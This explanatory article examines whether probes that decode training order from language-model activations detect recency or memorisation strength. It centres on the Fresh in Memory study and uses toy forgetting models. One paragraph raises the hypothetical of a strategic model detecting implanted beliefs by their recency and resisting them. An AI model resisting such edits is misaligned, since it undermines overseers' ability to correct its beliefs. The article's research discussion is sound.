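# Telling recency apart from memorisation strength when probing model representations

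## Recency, strength and why a probe can confuse them

A language model trains on some facts earlier than others, and the finished model's representations carry a trace of that order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that a linear probe, a simple classifier, could distinguish the earliest-trained items from the latest with about 90% accuracy. The model may store something like a date for what it has learned. Alternatively, it may retain recent material better, and the probe may detect only the strength of the memory. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in the 1960s, when they asked people how long ago a word had appeared in a list, or which of two words had appeared later (a judgment of recency). The experiments they designed to resolve it are a good starting point for tests on models.

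### Training, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The model reads real text, and at each position the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero when the probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

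Each such update is a training step, and the examples used to compute it form a batch. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a dataset of 1,000 examples split into batches of 50 takes 20 steps per epoch. An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on an item, so five epochs give the model five exposures to each example.

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, on a very large collection of mostly web text. Fine-tuning continues training on a new, usually much smaller dataset. It is useful for research on memory because the researcher chooses what the model trains on and in what order. A training stage is a block of fine-tuning on one dataset, and several stages in a row give a model a known training history.

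When the finished model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers for each token. That vector is an activation. It depends on the text and on the weights, so whatever training did to the weights may show up in it. To look for a sign of training order, a researcher gives the model a question about each item, records the activation at one chosen layer and token, and labels it "early" or "late" according to the item's training stage. Logistic regression then looks for a vector *w* and a constant *b* such that

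p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

comes out near 1 when the activation *a* belongs to a late item and near 0 when it belongs to an early one. The language model itself stays frozen, and only *w* and *b* change. A threshold, here 0.5, turns p into a verdict.

An activation can have thousands of entries, so some *w* will separate almost any two groups by chance. Accuracy on the items that trained the probe therefore means little, and the researcher instead scores the probe on items held out from its training. The language model did train on these held-out items, each in its proper stage. If the held-out set has as many early items as late ones, guessing gives 50% accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with an influential early version of this probing method, which they used to measure how well information could be linearly decoded at different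 layers of a network.

### Two quantities that usually rise together

Recency is how long ago an item's last exposure was, counted in training steps, stages or intervening items. Memorisation strength, or strength for short, is how well the model retains the item now, regardless of its exposure history. Neither definition implies anything about the other, but the two are correlated in an ordinary training run.

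Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on six datasets in turn, for eight epochs each, and tests it at the end. Under a toy rule, each epoch adds one unit of strength to an item, and each later training stage halves that strength.

| Training stage | Exposures per item | Stages since last exposure | Strength at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
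| 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The last two columns put the datasets in the same order, so a probe that detects strength will sort early from late just as well as one that detects recency. Testing on held-out items can't distinguish the two probes, because those items follow the same pattern as the rest. The halving is arbitrary, and any steady forgetting gives the same order as long as every item gets the same number of exposures.

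Real models forget roughly like this, with important exceptions. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, took models whose pretraining order is public and correlated the position of each training text with the probability the finished model gave it. Later texts tended to get higher probabilities. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but unmistakable with enough texts. This is compatible with an earlier result that seems to contradict it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, found that sequences a model had memorised verbatim were spread evenly over the training run, and concluded that order has little impact on memorisation. But verbatim memorisation is a pass-or-fail measure, so a slight trend in probabilities could easily have no visible effect on the number of sequences that pass.

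Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a small model on 500 billion tokens without repeating any, and compared its loss on text from various points earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. The reduction in loss on trained text was largest about 0.15 billion tokens after the model was trained on it, and shrank substantially between 1 and 5 billion tokens. Forgetting was therefore gradual, although the most recent text was not quite the best retained.

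The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can break the link between recency and strength. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, evaluated trained models on their own training batches in the original order. In one run, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the model did best on batches from before the drop. With AdamW, the standard optimiser, an update contributes more to the final weights when the learning rate is high, and its contribution decays with every later step. The contributions of the last batches in that run had little time to decay, but they were small to begin with. Anyone who suspects that a probe is detecting strength should therefore measure how retention varies over the run, rather than assume that the newest items are the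 strongest.

### Many histories, one strength

The most useful statement of the problem comes from an article on human memory, Hintzman and Block's *Repetition and Memory* (1971), which compares two accounts of what happens when a person sees the same word several times. On the strength account, each repetition adds to a single trace, the lasting record that an exposure is assumed to leave in memory. On the multiple-trace account, each repetition leaves its own trace with its own "time tag". Hintzman and Block characterised the difference as one of path dependence. A path-dependent record preserves how it came about, so different histories remain distinguishable. Strength is path-independent, so if two schedules of repetition produce the same strength and memory stores nothing else, the person cannot tell which schedule occurred. The psychologists Anderson and Bower described strength as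 "ahistorical" because of this limitation.

Under the toy rule, different histories can easily produce the same strength, so the final strength alone can't show which one occurred. For example, eight epochs in stage 6 leave a strength of 8. So do 16 epochs in stage 5 after one halving, 32 epochs in stage 4 after two, and eight epochs in stage 5 followed by four in stage 6.

Hintzman and Block wrote about how memory represents frequency, and noted that whether strength also represents recency is a separate question. (Hinrichs had proposed a strength theory of recency judgments in 1970.) But their argument also applies to recency, because it depends only on the fact that many histories lead to the same strength. They tested it by giving people words with different patterns of repetition and asking for judgments that a single strength could not support.

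For a probe, the argument yields a prediction that an experiment can check. Write *R* for an item's recency, *M* for its strength and *a* for its activation. The claim that activations register history only through strength is

P(a | M, R) = P(a | M).

If activations encode only strength, then among items of equal strength they carry no information about whether an item is early or late. If such a set contains as many early items as late ones, any probe, however sophisticated, should score 50% on held-out items from it. A score reliably above 50% refutes the pure-strength account, provided that the items really are equal in strength.

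The reverse comparison holds recency fixed. Give some items two epochs in stage 6 and others eight. A probe that reads only recency should treat them alike, and if it calls the eight-epoch items "later", strength is feeding into its verdict. Ordinary training runs supply neither comparison, which is why the researcher has to build them in: *items of equal strength and different history, or items of equal recency and different strength.*

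A conflict pair can also set recency against strength by pairing an older, strongly memorised item with a newer, weakly memorised one. For example, an item with 32 epochs in stage 4 has a strength of 8, and one with two epochs in stage 6 has a strength of 2. A probe that reads strength should get the order of such pairs wrong and so score below chance.

The accounts do not exclude each other. Hintzman and Block allowed that repetitions might strengthen some shared component of a trace while leaving other components distinct, and an activation could likewise carry both strength and date. A probe might then pass the equal-strength comparison and fail the equal-recency one. Even passing the equal-strength comparison does not establish that a probe detects time. Thirty-two epochs in stage 4 and eight in stage 6 may be equal in strength, but they also differ in the number of exposures, and a probe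 that separated them could be relying on that number. Beating chance at equal strength shows that the activations retain some information about the training path, but further comparisons are needed to show that this information is about time.

### Decoding, separate representation and use

Discussions of results like these tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that recency can be *decoded*, meaning that a probe predicts the training stage of held-out items from activations better than chance. Ordinary probing establishes this, and it holds even if the probe relies entirely on memorisation strength.

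A stronger claim is that the model represents recency *separately* from strength, so that activations still differ with recency when strength is equal. Probe accuracy alone cannot establish this. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem with grammar. A probe may appear to find grammatical categories in a model's activations when it has found only the identities of individual words, because particular words go with particular categories. Similarly, a probe for recency could be detecting strength if the two are correlated. The remedy is to compare activations for items that differ in recency but have equal strength.

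A further claim is that the model *uses* recency, meaning that the information affects its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain activations, yet swapping those activations for others left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, swaps flipped the prediction although probes recovered little about the count. Testing for use therefore requires interfering with the model, for example by removing the information the probe found and checking whether behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues did this and found that probe accuracy need not track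 how much the information matters to the task.

Neither of the two stronger claims implies the other. A model might hold a separate record of recency and never use it. Or it might seem to act on recency while relying only on strength, much as a person might mistake a vivid memory for a recent one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to report the training stage of an item, which shows that the model's own computations can access this information, but they noted that they could not claim that models use it in ordinary operation. The ability to report a stage also doesn't show whether the report is based on a date or on strength.

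The distinction matters for attempts to edit what a model believes. Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on consistent synthetic documents can overwrite its long-held beliefs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently strategic model could detect such implants by their recency and resist them, and whether finding one implant would let it identify others inserted at the same time, but they tested neither possibility. A model that could tell when it learned something would at least have the information it needed. If it registered only strength, it would be much easier to fool, because extra training on an old fact would make that fact look new, and an implant trained just enough to match the strength of older beliefs would not stand out.

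## The training-order probe: what was done and what it found

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on six datasets in turn, so that the training order was known. They posted the study in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, with the same headline figures. The training order shows up in the model's activations under almost every variation they tried. It is less clear exactly what the activations reflect, and some of the best evidence against the idea that they simply reflect recency comes from the team's own experiments.

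### A model with a known history

The datasets contain questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. Llama had already learned about people like Cleopatra in pretraining, so the researchers replaced each person's name with a random alias, such as "sjdhf", in every question about them. In a typical sample, the question is when sjdhf was born and the answer is "1st century BC". Each alias has four samples, covering facts such as birth, occupation and nationality. A second, more natural version of the data uses aliases like "prickly cyan mouse" and much more varied wording.

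The six groups of aliases do not overlap, and each has roughly 2,700 members. The model trained on one group at a time, in stages of five epochs, so each alias had 20 exposures (four samples times five epochs), all within one stage. At 128 samples per batch, a stage lasted a little over 400 steps and the whole run about 2,500. The learning rate stayed constant, which avoids the complication that Bergsma and colleagues found when the rate drops late in a run.

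Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the model with questions like "What does sjdhf mean?" The model had never trained on questions of this form and had no memorised answers to them, since no training sample revealed whom an alias stood for. The prompt stopped before the answer, and the researchers recorded the activation at every layer and token. For each pair of stages, they trained a logistic-regression probe on 80% of the aliases and scored it on the other 20%.

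### Six centroids in training order

A centroid is the average activation of all test items from one training stage, so six stages give six centroids, c₁ to c₆, at any given layer and token. To see whether they follow an order, the researchers took the difference c₁ − c₆, averaged it over two fine-tuning runs and four test questions, and used the result, *d*, as an axis. The position of stage *k* on this axis is

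x_k = (c_k · d) / |d|.

At layer 13 of 16, on the last token of the question, the six positions were in the exact order of training in all four plotted runs. Each run had its own random aliases and test question.

Part of this result follows from how the axis was built. It runs between stage 1 and stage 6, so those two must fall at opposite ends in the runs used to build it. But the construction doesn't fix the order of the four stages in between, which random placement would get right one time in 24, and two of the four runs were not used to build the axis. An axis built from stages 5 and 6 alone also put all the earlier stages in order. The exceptions were axes built from stages 1 and 2 or from stages 2 and 3, which misplaced some neighbouring stages in several runs.

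Plotted against a second axis, the centroids of each run lie on a roughly straight line, with wider gaps between the recent stages than between the old ones. But in the plane that captures most of the variation among the centroids, they form a slight curve. That plane accounts for 1.13% of the variance of individual activations, so single items from different stages overlap heavily.

The lines from the four runs are also nearly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues infer that the direction probably already existed in the pretrained model, because they would expect fine-tuning to create a different one in each run. This is plausible but not conclusive, because all four runs started from the same weights, which could have led them to similar new directions.

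### Accuracy for each pair of stages

The probes matter because centroids give little information about single items. The table shows the percentage of held-out aliases that each probe assigned to the correct one of two stages, again at layer 13 and the last token.

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | 52 | 59 | 71 | 84 | 91 |
| **Stage 2** | | 53 | 65 | 80 | 90 |
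| **Stage 3** | | | 55 | 73 | 85 |
| **Stage 4** | | | | 62 | 78 |
| **Stage 5** | | | | | 62 |

The often-quoted 90% accuracy is the probe's best result, from distinguishing the first stage from the last. Neighbouring stages are hard to tell apart, and for the two oldest the probe barely beats guessing. The activations distinguish recent stages more clearly than old ones, even when the gap between stages is the same. Among pairs three stages apart, accuracy rises from 71% for stages 1 and 4 to 80% for stages 2 and 5 and 85% for stages 3 and 6.

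An earlier workshop paper on the same project, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency* (2025), mainly used two datasets and reported 90% accuracy between them. Accuracy was only 62% for stages 5 and 6 of the six-stage run, which are also neighbours, probably because those stages were shorter. If the workshop runs split the 16,000 aliases in half, as the later paper's two-stage runs did, each stage lasted about 1,250 steps. This is the distance from stage 3 to stage 6 in the six-stage run, where the probe scored 85% with a third as many aliases to learn from. Accuracy may therefore depend on the amount of training between two datasets rather than the number of stages.

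If a single direction carried the training order, probes for different pairs of stages should resemble one another. The researchers compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The probe for stages 1 and 6 has an average similarity of 0.65 with the others, but the probes for stages 1 and 2 and for stages 5 and 6 have a similarity of only 0.07. That low figure is weak evidence against a single direction, because the probe for stages 1 and 2 scores only 52% and its direction is therefore largely noise. The similarity of 0.11 between the probes for stages 4 and 5 and for stages 5 and 6 is more informative, since both probes reach 62%. However, stage 5 is the later stage in one pair and the earlier stage in the other, so any quirk of that dataset pushes the two vectors apart. These results are compatible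 with one main direction, but they support it less strongly than the centroid plots do.

The basic effect is robust. Accuracy rose above chance only after the first tokens of the alias, because the prompts are identical up to that point. It was highest at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question, in layers 8 to 16. With the more natural data, the best probes reached about 80%. The pattern also appeared in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe for the first and last stages scored about 85%. Llama was trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Accuracy fell to 50% in the sanity checks, for instance when the model trained on all six datasets mixed together from the start.

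### What moves a dataset along the axis

So far the evidence shows that activations differ with training order in a run where only the order differed by design. To find out which aspect of the training history matters, Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed that history and looked at how the centroids moved.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues began with snapshots of the model after each training stage. Datasets the model had not yet trained on sat at one end of the axis, the newest dataset at the other, and older ones in between. From stage 4 onwards, the stage 1 dataset was indistinguishable on this axis from data the model had never seen. The activations still held the distinction, since a second axis, drawn between unseen data and the stage 1 dataset, always separated seen from unseen data. Surprisingly, this second axis also put the trained datasets in the order of training. Ferrando and colleagues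 had reported in 2024 that probes can separate entities a model knows from those it doesn't. The new result suggests that their yes-or-no signal may be part of a graded one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues allow that both could reflect "some notion of confidence".

After the sixth stage, the researchers added a seventh in which the model trained again on one of the first five datasets. That dataset moved to the most recent end of the axis. Its date of first exposure had not changed, so the axis does not mainly reflect that date. Datasets that had followed the re-exposed one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed. For example, after re-exposure to the stage 4 dataset, stages 5 and 6 could swap places, although the model had still last trained on stage 5 before stage 6. If the axis simply recorded dates of last exposure, those two would have kept their order.

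**Extra epochs.** In another set of runs, one stage (2, 3, 4 or 5) lasted 15 epochs instead of five. Its centroid moved further towards the recent end, and the gap to the stage before it widened. Recency would predict some of the widening, since the ten extra epochs put over 800 more steps between the previous dataset and the test. The shift of the longer stage is harder to explain by recency, because the model had trained on it three times as much but no more recently than in the standard run. The order of the six centroids stayed the same in every case. The researchers expect that a big enough imbalance, such as a stage of 30 epochs followed by one of three, would reverse the order, but they did not report such a run.

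The order signal might have come from training on the same samples five times. To check, the researchers wrote 20 different samples per alias instead of four and trained on them for a single epoch. Probe accuracy matched that of the standard natural-style run, so the signal doesn't depend on repeated sentences. It may still depend on repeated aliases, because each alias had 20 exposures under both schedules.

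The most puzzling result came from training for 30 more epochs on all six datasets shuffled together, about 15,000 steps, or six times as long as the original run. This training treated early and late aliases alike, so by the end every alias was equally recent. The centroids had moved closer together but kept their original order, and a freshly trained probe could still tell stage 1 from stage 6 with about 63% accuracy, down from over 90%. With the natural data, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%.

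Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that this "somewhat conflicts" with the idea that the direction tracks recency. They consider whether it might track the average date of all exposures instead, which would still differ between early and late aliases after the mixed training. Some arithmetic shows why they doubt this as well. The first and last stages lie about 2,080 steps apart. After *n* mixed epochs, only five of an alias's 5 + *n* epochs differ in date, so the gap between the two average dates is

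2,080 × 5 / (5 + n) steps.

The gap shrinks to 1,040 steps after five mixed epochs and to about 300 after 30. If accuracy depended on the gap, it should have kept falling throughout, but it dropped during the first few epochs and then stayed mostly flat. The researchers suggest that gradient descent may leave a difference in place if it does not interfere with the task. This could explain why a residue persists, but not what the residue is.

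### Dating an alias and dating a fact

In all of these experiments, the model learned all its facts about a given alias in the same stage. So a probe that places "sjdhf" in stage 6 may have detected something about the alias as a whole rather than when the model learned any particular fact. One further experiment distinguishes these possibilities.

This experiment uses two training stages, and every person appears in both, with different questions in each. The model might train on one person's birth date in stage 1 and occupation in stage 2, and on another's in the opposite order. All aliases therefore have the same overall history, so detecting that an alias is familiar or appeared recently in training doesn't help the probe. It has to determine in which stage the model trained on a specific question about an alias. Unlike in the main experiments, the test prompt is a question from the training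 data.

Accuracy on individual training samples was only about 60%, and it fell to chance after mixed training, whereas the signal for whole aliases survived. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the model's robust record of when it encountered an entity is probably different from its weak record of individual training samples.

The two signals are hard to compare because an alias had 20 exposures in its stage in the main experiments, while a single question about it would have had only five if the training schedule was otherwise the same. That difference could produce a fainter signal even if both kinds of record worked alike. Still, the 90% figure applies only to names that appeared in one block of training. There is much weaker evidence that activations distinguish two facts about the same person learned at different times. This matters for the worry about implanted beliefs, since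 an implant will often be a new claim about a subject already covered in training.

### Self-report, doubts and responses

For the self-report experiment, the researchers further fine-tuned a model that had been trained on two datasets in sequence, this time to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. They used 80% of the aliases for this fine-tuning, and the model answered correctly for 79.8% of the rest. It had received no stage labels for those remaining aliases, so it must have learned a general cue. But the extra training also taught it which cue to use. The researchers leave open whether a model can ever report such information without that training.

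Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the signal "a timestamp" in their conclusion, but they are more cautious about recency in the body of the paper. In discussing limitations, they write that it is "still unclear what exactly underpins the phenomenon". The signal remained at most token positions after they balanced the early and late items on measures such as activation size and output confidence, so they rejected several simple explanations. In conference slides from March 2026, they still describe training-order recency as "a good interpretation".

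They also considered why a model would keep track of training order. If documents on the same topic tend to come close together in training, a model could lower its loss by favouring what it had learned recently. They did not find this explanation very convincing, because it requires pretraining data to arrive in a non-random order.

In every experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models of at most eight billion parameters on one of two versions of what they call a relatively toy dataset. They do not know whether the same direction would emerge in a model trained from scratch, or whether it could reveal the order of pretraining data. Pretraining order does have a lasting effect on a model's output. Potts (2026) explains in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* that the correlation between training order and text probability, which Kuditipudi and colleagues used to trace a model's origins,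 can still be detected after further fine-tuning. But that correlation is measured over many texts, so it does not establish that any direction in the activations indicates when the model was trained on a single item.

There appears to be no independent replication so far. The most relevant outside response, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, is a post reporting a short experiment on the original Llama-3.2-1B. It fitted a linear map from the activation at each token to the score the model had given that token one step earlier, before reading it. In the second half of the network, apart from the last layer, the map explained more than 60% of the variance. Activations thus linearly encode how well the model has just predicted the text, and the post suggests that this might account for the training-order result if the model has a lower loss on recent data.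 This would fit the location of the signal, since a model that has trained on "sjdhf" should find the end of the alias easier to predict once it has read the beginning. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced their items on the probabilities of earlier tokens and saw almost no effect at most positions. The post did not examine any of the fine-tuned models, so it did not test this explanation.

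## Which of these results a pure strength signal would also produce

Most of these findings would also appear in a network that stored no information about when it was trained on each item. We can identify them by assuming that strength is the only information activations carry about an item's training history, and by extending the toy rule that each epoch adds one unit of strength.

### A strength-only account

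Let d now stand for the fraction of strength that survives each later stage, where the earlier toy rule fixed it at one half. With five epochs per stage, a dataset from stage *k* ends the six-stage run with strength

M_k = 5 × d^(6−k).

Suppose also that an item's activation is a fixed starting point, plus its strength times a fixed direction *v*, plus scatter from everything else that distinguishes one item from another:

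a = a₀ + M·v + scatter.

Averaging over a dataset removes most of the scatter, so the six centroids lie along *v* at positions M₁ to M₆. Because d is below 1, these positions follow the order of training. The gap between one stage and the next is

M_(k+1) − M_k = 5(1 − d) × d^(5−k),

so each gap is 1/d times as wide as the one before it. At d = 0.5, the gaps grow from 0.16 between the two oldest stages to 2.5 between the two newest. The account therefore produces both the order of the centroids and the wider spacing of the recent ones.

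A pure strength signal would also let a probe generalise to unseen aliases. Once the probe has learned *v* from some aliases, it can measure the strength of any others, and the typical strength of an alias depends on its stage.

Re-exposing a dataset adds five units to its remaining strength and multiplies the strength of every other dataset by d. The re-exposed dataset ends up above 5 and no other exceeds 5d, so it lands at the recent end regardless of its original stage. The date of last exposure predicts the same result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered the average date of all exposures as an alternative, but it predicts a different order. A dataset trained equally in stages 1 and 7 has an average date of stage 4, which should put it behind the datasets from stages 5 and 6, yet re-exposed datasets moved to the most recent position.

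A stage of 15 epochs leaves three times the strength of a normal one, so a pure strength signal should move its centroid towards the recent end, away from the stage before it. The study found this shift, which recency alone doesn't predict.

### How much the network would have to forget

The result with extra epochs is also hard to explain by strength alone, because the longer stage kept its place in the order. After one more stage, a dataset trained for 15 epochs has a remaining strength of 15d, while the dataset that followed it, trained for 5 epochs, has a strength of 5. The longer stage stays behind only if 15d < 5, so d must be below one-third. The network must therefore forget more than two-thirds of a dataset's strength in every later stage.

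The researchers extended stage 2, 3, 4 or 5 in separate runs, and the order held in all four. Extending only stage 6 would not have given this bound, since no stage follows it. Together, the four runs constrain forgetting even if the fraction that survives each stage varies. Let f(n) be the fraction of strength left after n later stages. The run with a long stage 5 requires f(1) < 1/3, the run with a long stage 4 requires f(2) < f(1)/3, and so on to f(4) < f(3)/3. Less than 1/81 of a dataset's strength could therefore survive four later stages.

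Such steep and steady forgetting would be unusual. *FOREVER* (2026) tracked the loss on earlier tasks while a small Qwen3 model trained on new ones, and found that forgetting was about seven times faster early on than later. If forgetting slows this way, the bound is harder to meet for the older stages. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned four sets of 500 facts in turn, and kept 31% of its recall of the first set after learning the other three. If each later set did the same proportional damage, about 68% of the recall survived each one, twice what the bound allows. However, that method writes successive updates into the same limited space, so its figure may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

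The probe accuracies also suggest slower forgetting. Suppose that aliases from every stage scatter around their centroid in the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ along *v*. The best possible accuracy for stages *i* and *j* is then

Φ(|M_i − M_j| / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choosing σ so that stages 1 and 6 give the observed 91% fixes the prediction for every other pair. The table compares some of these predictions with the results, in per cent.

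| Stages compared | Observed | Predicted, d = 1/3 | Predicted, d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 71 | 56 | 70 |
| 1 and 5 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| 4 and 6 | 78 | 88 | 79 |
| 5 and 6 | 62 | 82 | 69 |

With d = 0.7, the predictions for all 14 remaining pairs are within seven points of the observed accuracy. With d = 1/3, the account puts stage 6 much too far from stage 5 and the older stages too close together. Real probes have limited training data and tend to understate small differences, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-point error for stages 5 and 6.

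Activations might respond less than proportionally to strength, so the accuracies do not measure forgetting directly. If activations varied with the cube root of strength, d = 1/3 would produce almost the same spacing as d = 0.7 does in the table. But such compression does not relax the one-third bound, because it cannot change which of two strengths is greater.

Diminishing returns do relax it. The fifteenth epoch on a fact probably adds much less than the first, because the loss has less room to fall. Suppose strength has a ceiling, and each block of five epochs leaves a fraction q of the remaining distance to it. Five epochs then take a new dataset to 1 − q of the ceiling, and 15 epochs take it to 1 − q³. The longer stage stays behind the next one if

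d(1 − q³) < 1 − q, which simplifies to d < 1 / (1 + q + q²).

When q is close to 1, learning hardly slows down and the bound is again one-third. If five epochs cover half the distance, up to 57% of the strength can survive each stage. If they cover 70%, the bound rises to 72%, which is high enough to allow the value of d that fits the accuracies.

The gain per epoch may also increase over a run. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that networks needed fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences, which tend to appear later in training, and inferred that networks become more efficient at memorising. If so, each new dataset is initially memorised more strongly than the last one was, and the bound loosens further. Later datasets could then end up more strongly memorised even if the model forgot nothing.

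The preserved order therefore rules out a strength signal with constant gains and moderate forgetting, but not strength signals in general. A more unequal schedule, such as the 30 epochs followed by three that Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested, would be a better test. Under the strength account with d = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the order would reverse, because the longer stage would retain at least 70% of the ceiling while the shorter one would reach only 51%. If the axis recorded only the date of last exposure, the order would stay the same however unequal the stages were.

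### Results that strength alone does not explain

The signal that remained after mixed training is a bigger problem. One mixed epoch lasted 500 steps, and five-sixths of its samples came from datasets other than any given one. That amounts to about 417 steps of other training, the same as one stage of the original run. If a fraction d of strength survives a stage, roughly the same fraction should survive a mixed epoch. Every dataset also gains equally from that epoch, so the gains cancel, and the difference between stages 1 and 6 after *n* mixed epochs is

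d^n × (M₆ − M₁).

At d = 0.7, only 3% of the difference remains after ten epochs and about 0.002% after 30. Probe accuracy should therefore have fallen to 50%, but it levelled off at about 63%. Diminishing returns don't explain this plateau, since they bring all the datasets towards the same ceiling. If mixed training prevented forgetting altogether, constant gains would preserve the full difference, and accuracy should not have dropped from over 90%.

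Simple recency fails here too, because mixed training left every alias equally recent.

A strength explanation is still possible if the toy rule leaves something out. Gradient descent barely updates the network on an item once that item's loss is close to zero, so a small difference in strength might last a long time. Measuring how well the network retains each group after mixed training would show whether there is such a difference. If there isn't, the activations must preserve some other consequence of the training order.

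Some evidence suggests that representations can persist after behaviour changes. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned without some of its rules. It distinguishes a fast suppression of the old behaviour from a much slower drift in the representations. A similar lag could leave a trace of training order in activations after it has disappeared from the answers, but the trace's persistence would not show that it encodes when the training happened.

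**Unseen and oldest data.** On the main axis, data from stage 1 eventually became indistinguishable from data the network had never trained on. Strength explains this well, because unseen data has a strength of zero and, at d = 0.5, stage 1 ends the run with a strength of 0.16, which is 3% of the way from zero to stage 6. But another axis clearly separated the oldest data from unseen data. Strength therefore cannot act along a single straight direction, because all the centroids would then lie on one line and their relative spacing would be the same on every axis.

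Strength could still act along a curve. Suppose activations have a second component equal to M / (M + 0.1), which rises steeply and then levels off. At d = 0.5, stage 1 is 62% of the way from unseen data to stage 6 on this component, and the trained datasets remain in order. Strength would then produce both projections, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the centroids do form a slight curve. But this curve is an extra assumption chosen to fit the result. Recency needs one too, because an unseen alias has no date of last exposure.

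**Reversals after re-exposure.** Neither the recency account nor the strength account predicts that re-exposing one dataset will change the order of the others. Their dates of last exposure stay the same, and uniform forgetting shrinks their strengths by the same factor. Retraining on one dataset may partly restore what the network learned from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which networks trained on a repeating cycle of data recovered performance on an item before they trained on it again. If retraining on stage 4 restored stage 5 more than stage 6, the order of their strengths could reverse along with the order of their centroids. Measuring retention of the stage 5 and stage 6 datasets would be an easy way to check this.

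### Evidence that activations carry strength

The account also requires activations to encode strength in a form that a linear probe can read. The most direct evidence is in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few directions from a large set, to look for directions that were active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown ones. Some directions distinguished the two groups for all four kinds of entity, and the best were in the middle layers.

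Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the smaller chat model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" direction could make it invent facts about a player who did not exist.

An entity counted as "known" if the model could recall its attributes, so these directions reflect something close to memorisation strength. They came from pretrained models, so the direction that Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected was present before fine-tuning could be a similar one. The token positions also suggest a link, because Ferrando and colleagues read the activation at the last token of an entity's name, and the training-order signal was strong at the end of the alias. But a contrast between the extremes of known and unknown does not establish a graded scale that could put six datasets in order.

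Strength may also involve more than one direction. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate signal, just before the answer, that helped distinguish correct from incorrect responses. Given a correct and an incorrect response, it ranked the pair correctly about 73% of the time. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several distinct linear representations of uncertainty within one model. These findings make it more plausible that strength could produce different spacing on different axes.

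The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* gives evidence of a graded signal, since a model's score for the correct token could be read from its activations. But this signal could explain the training-order result only if recent data has a lower loss than earlier data.

That condition is plausible for a constant learning rate, but it doesn't hold in every run. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) placed single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model. The effect of each copy mostly faded with further training. But at the end of the run, copies from early and late in the first 90% of training had about equally strong effects, because the learning-rate schedule cancelled out the forgetting. In that run, a probe that read only the loss would have had little information about when a document was seen.

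The post also measures the correct token's logit rather than its loss. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities, so a high logit for the correct token means a low loss only if the competing tokens score lower. The activation also comes after the model has processed that token, and some tokens tend to get higher logits than others, so part of the signal may reflect which token it was rather than how well the model memorised the text. A training-order probe can't use token identity this way when the aliases are random, because no token is systematically more common in one stage than another.

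The amount of exposure also affects representations in other ways. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's representation of the subject ("Miles Davis") to its representation of the answer ("trumpet"). They judged the map by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer as intended. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of how often subjects and answers appeared together in pretraining. Near-perfect maps formed after an average of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 joint appearances in the two larger models and about 4,400 in the smallest, regardless of when in pretraining they occurred.

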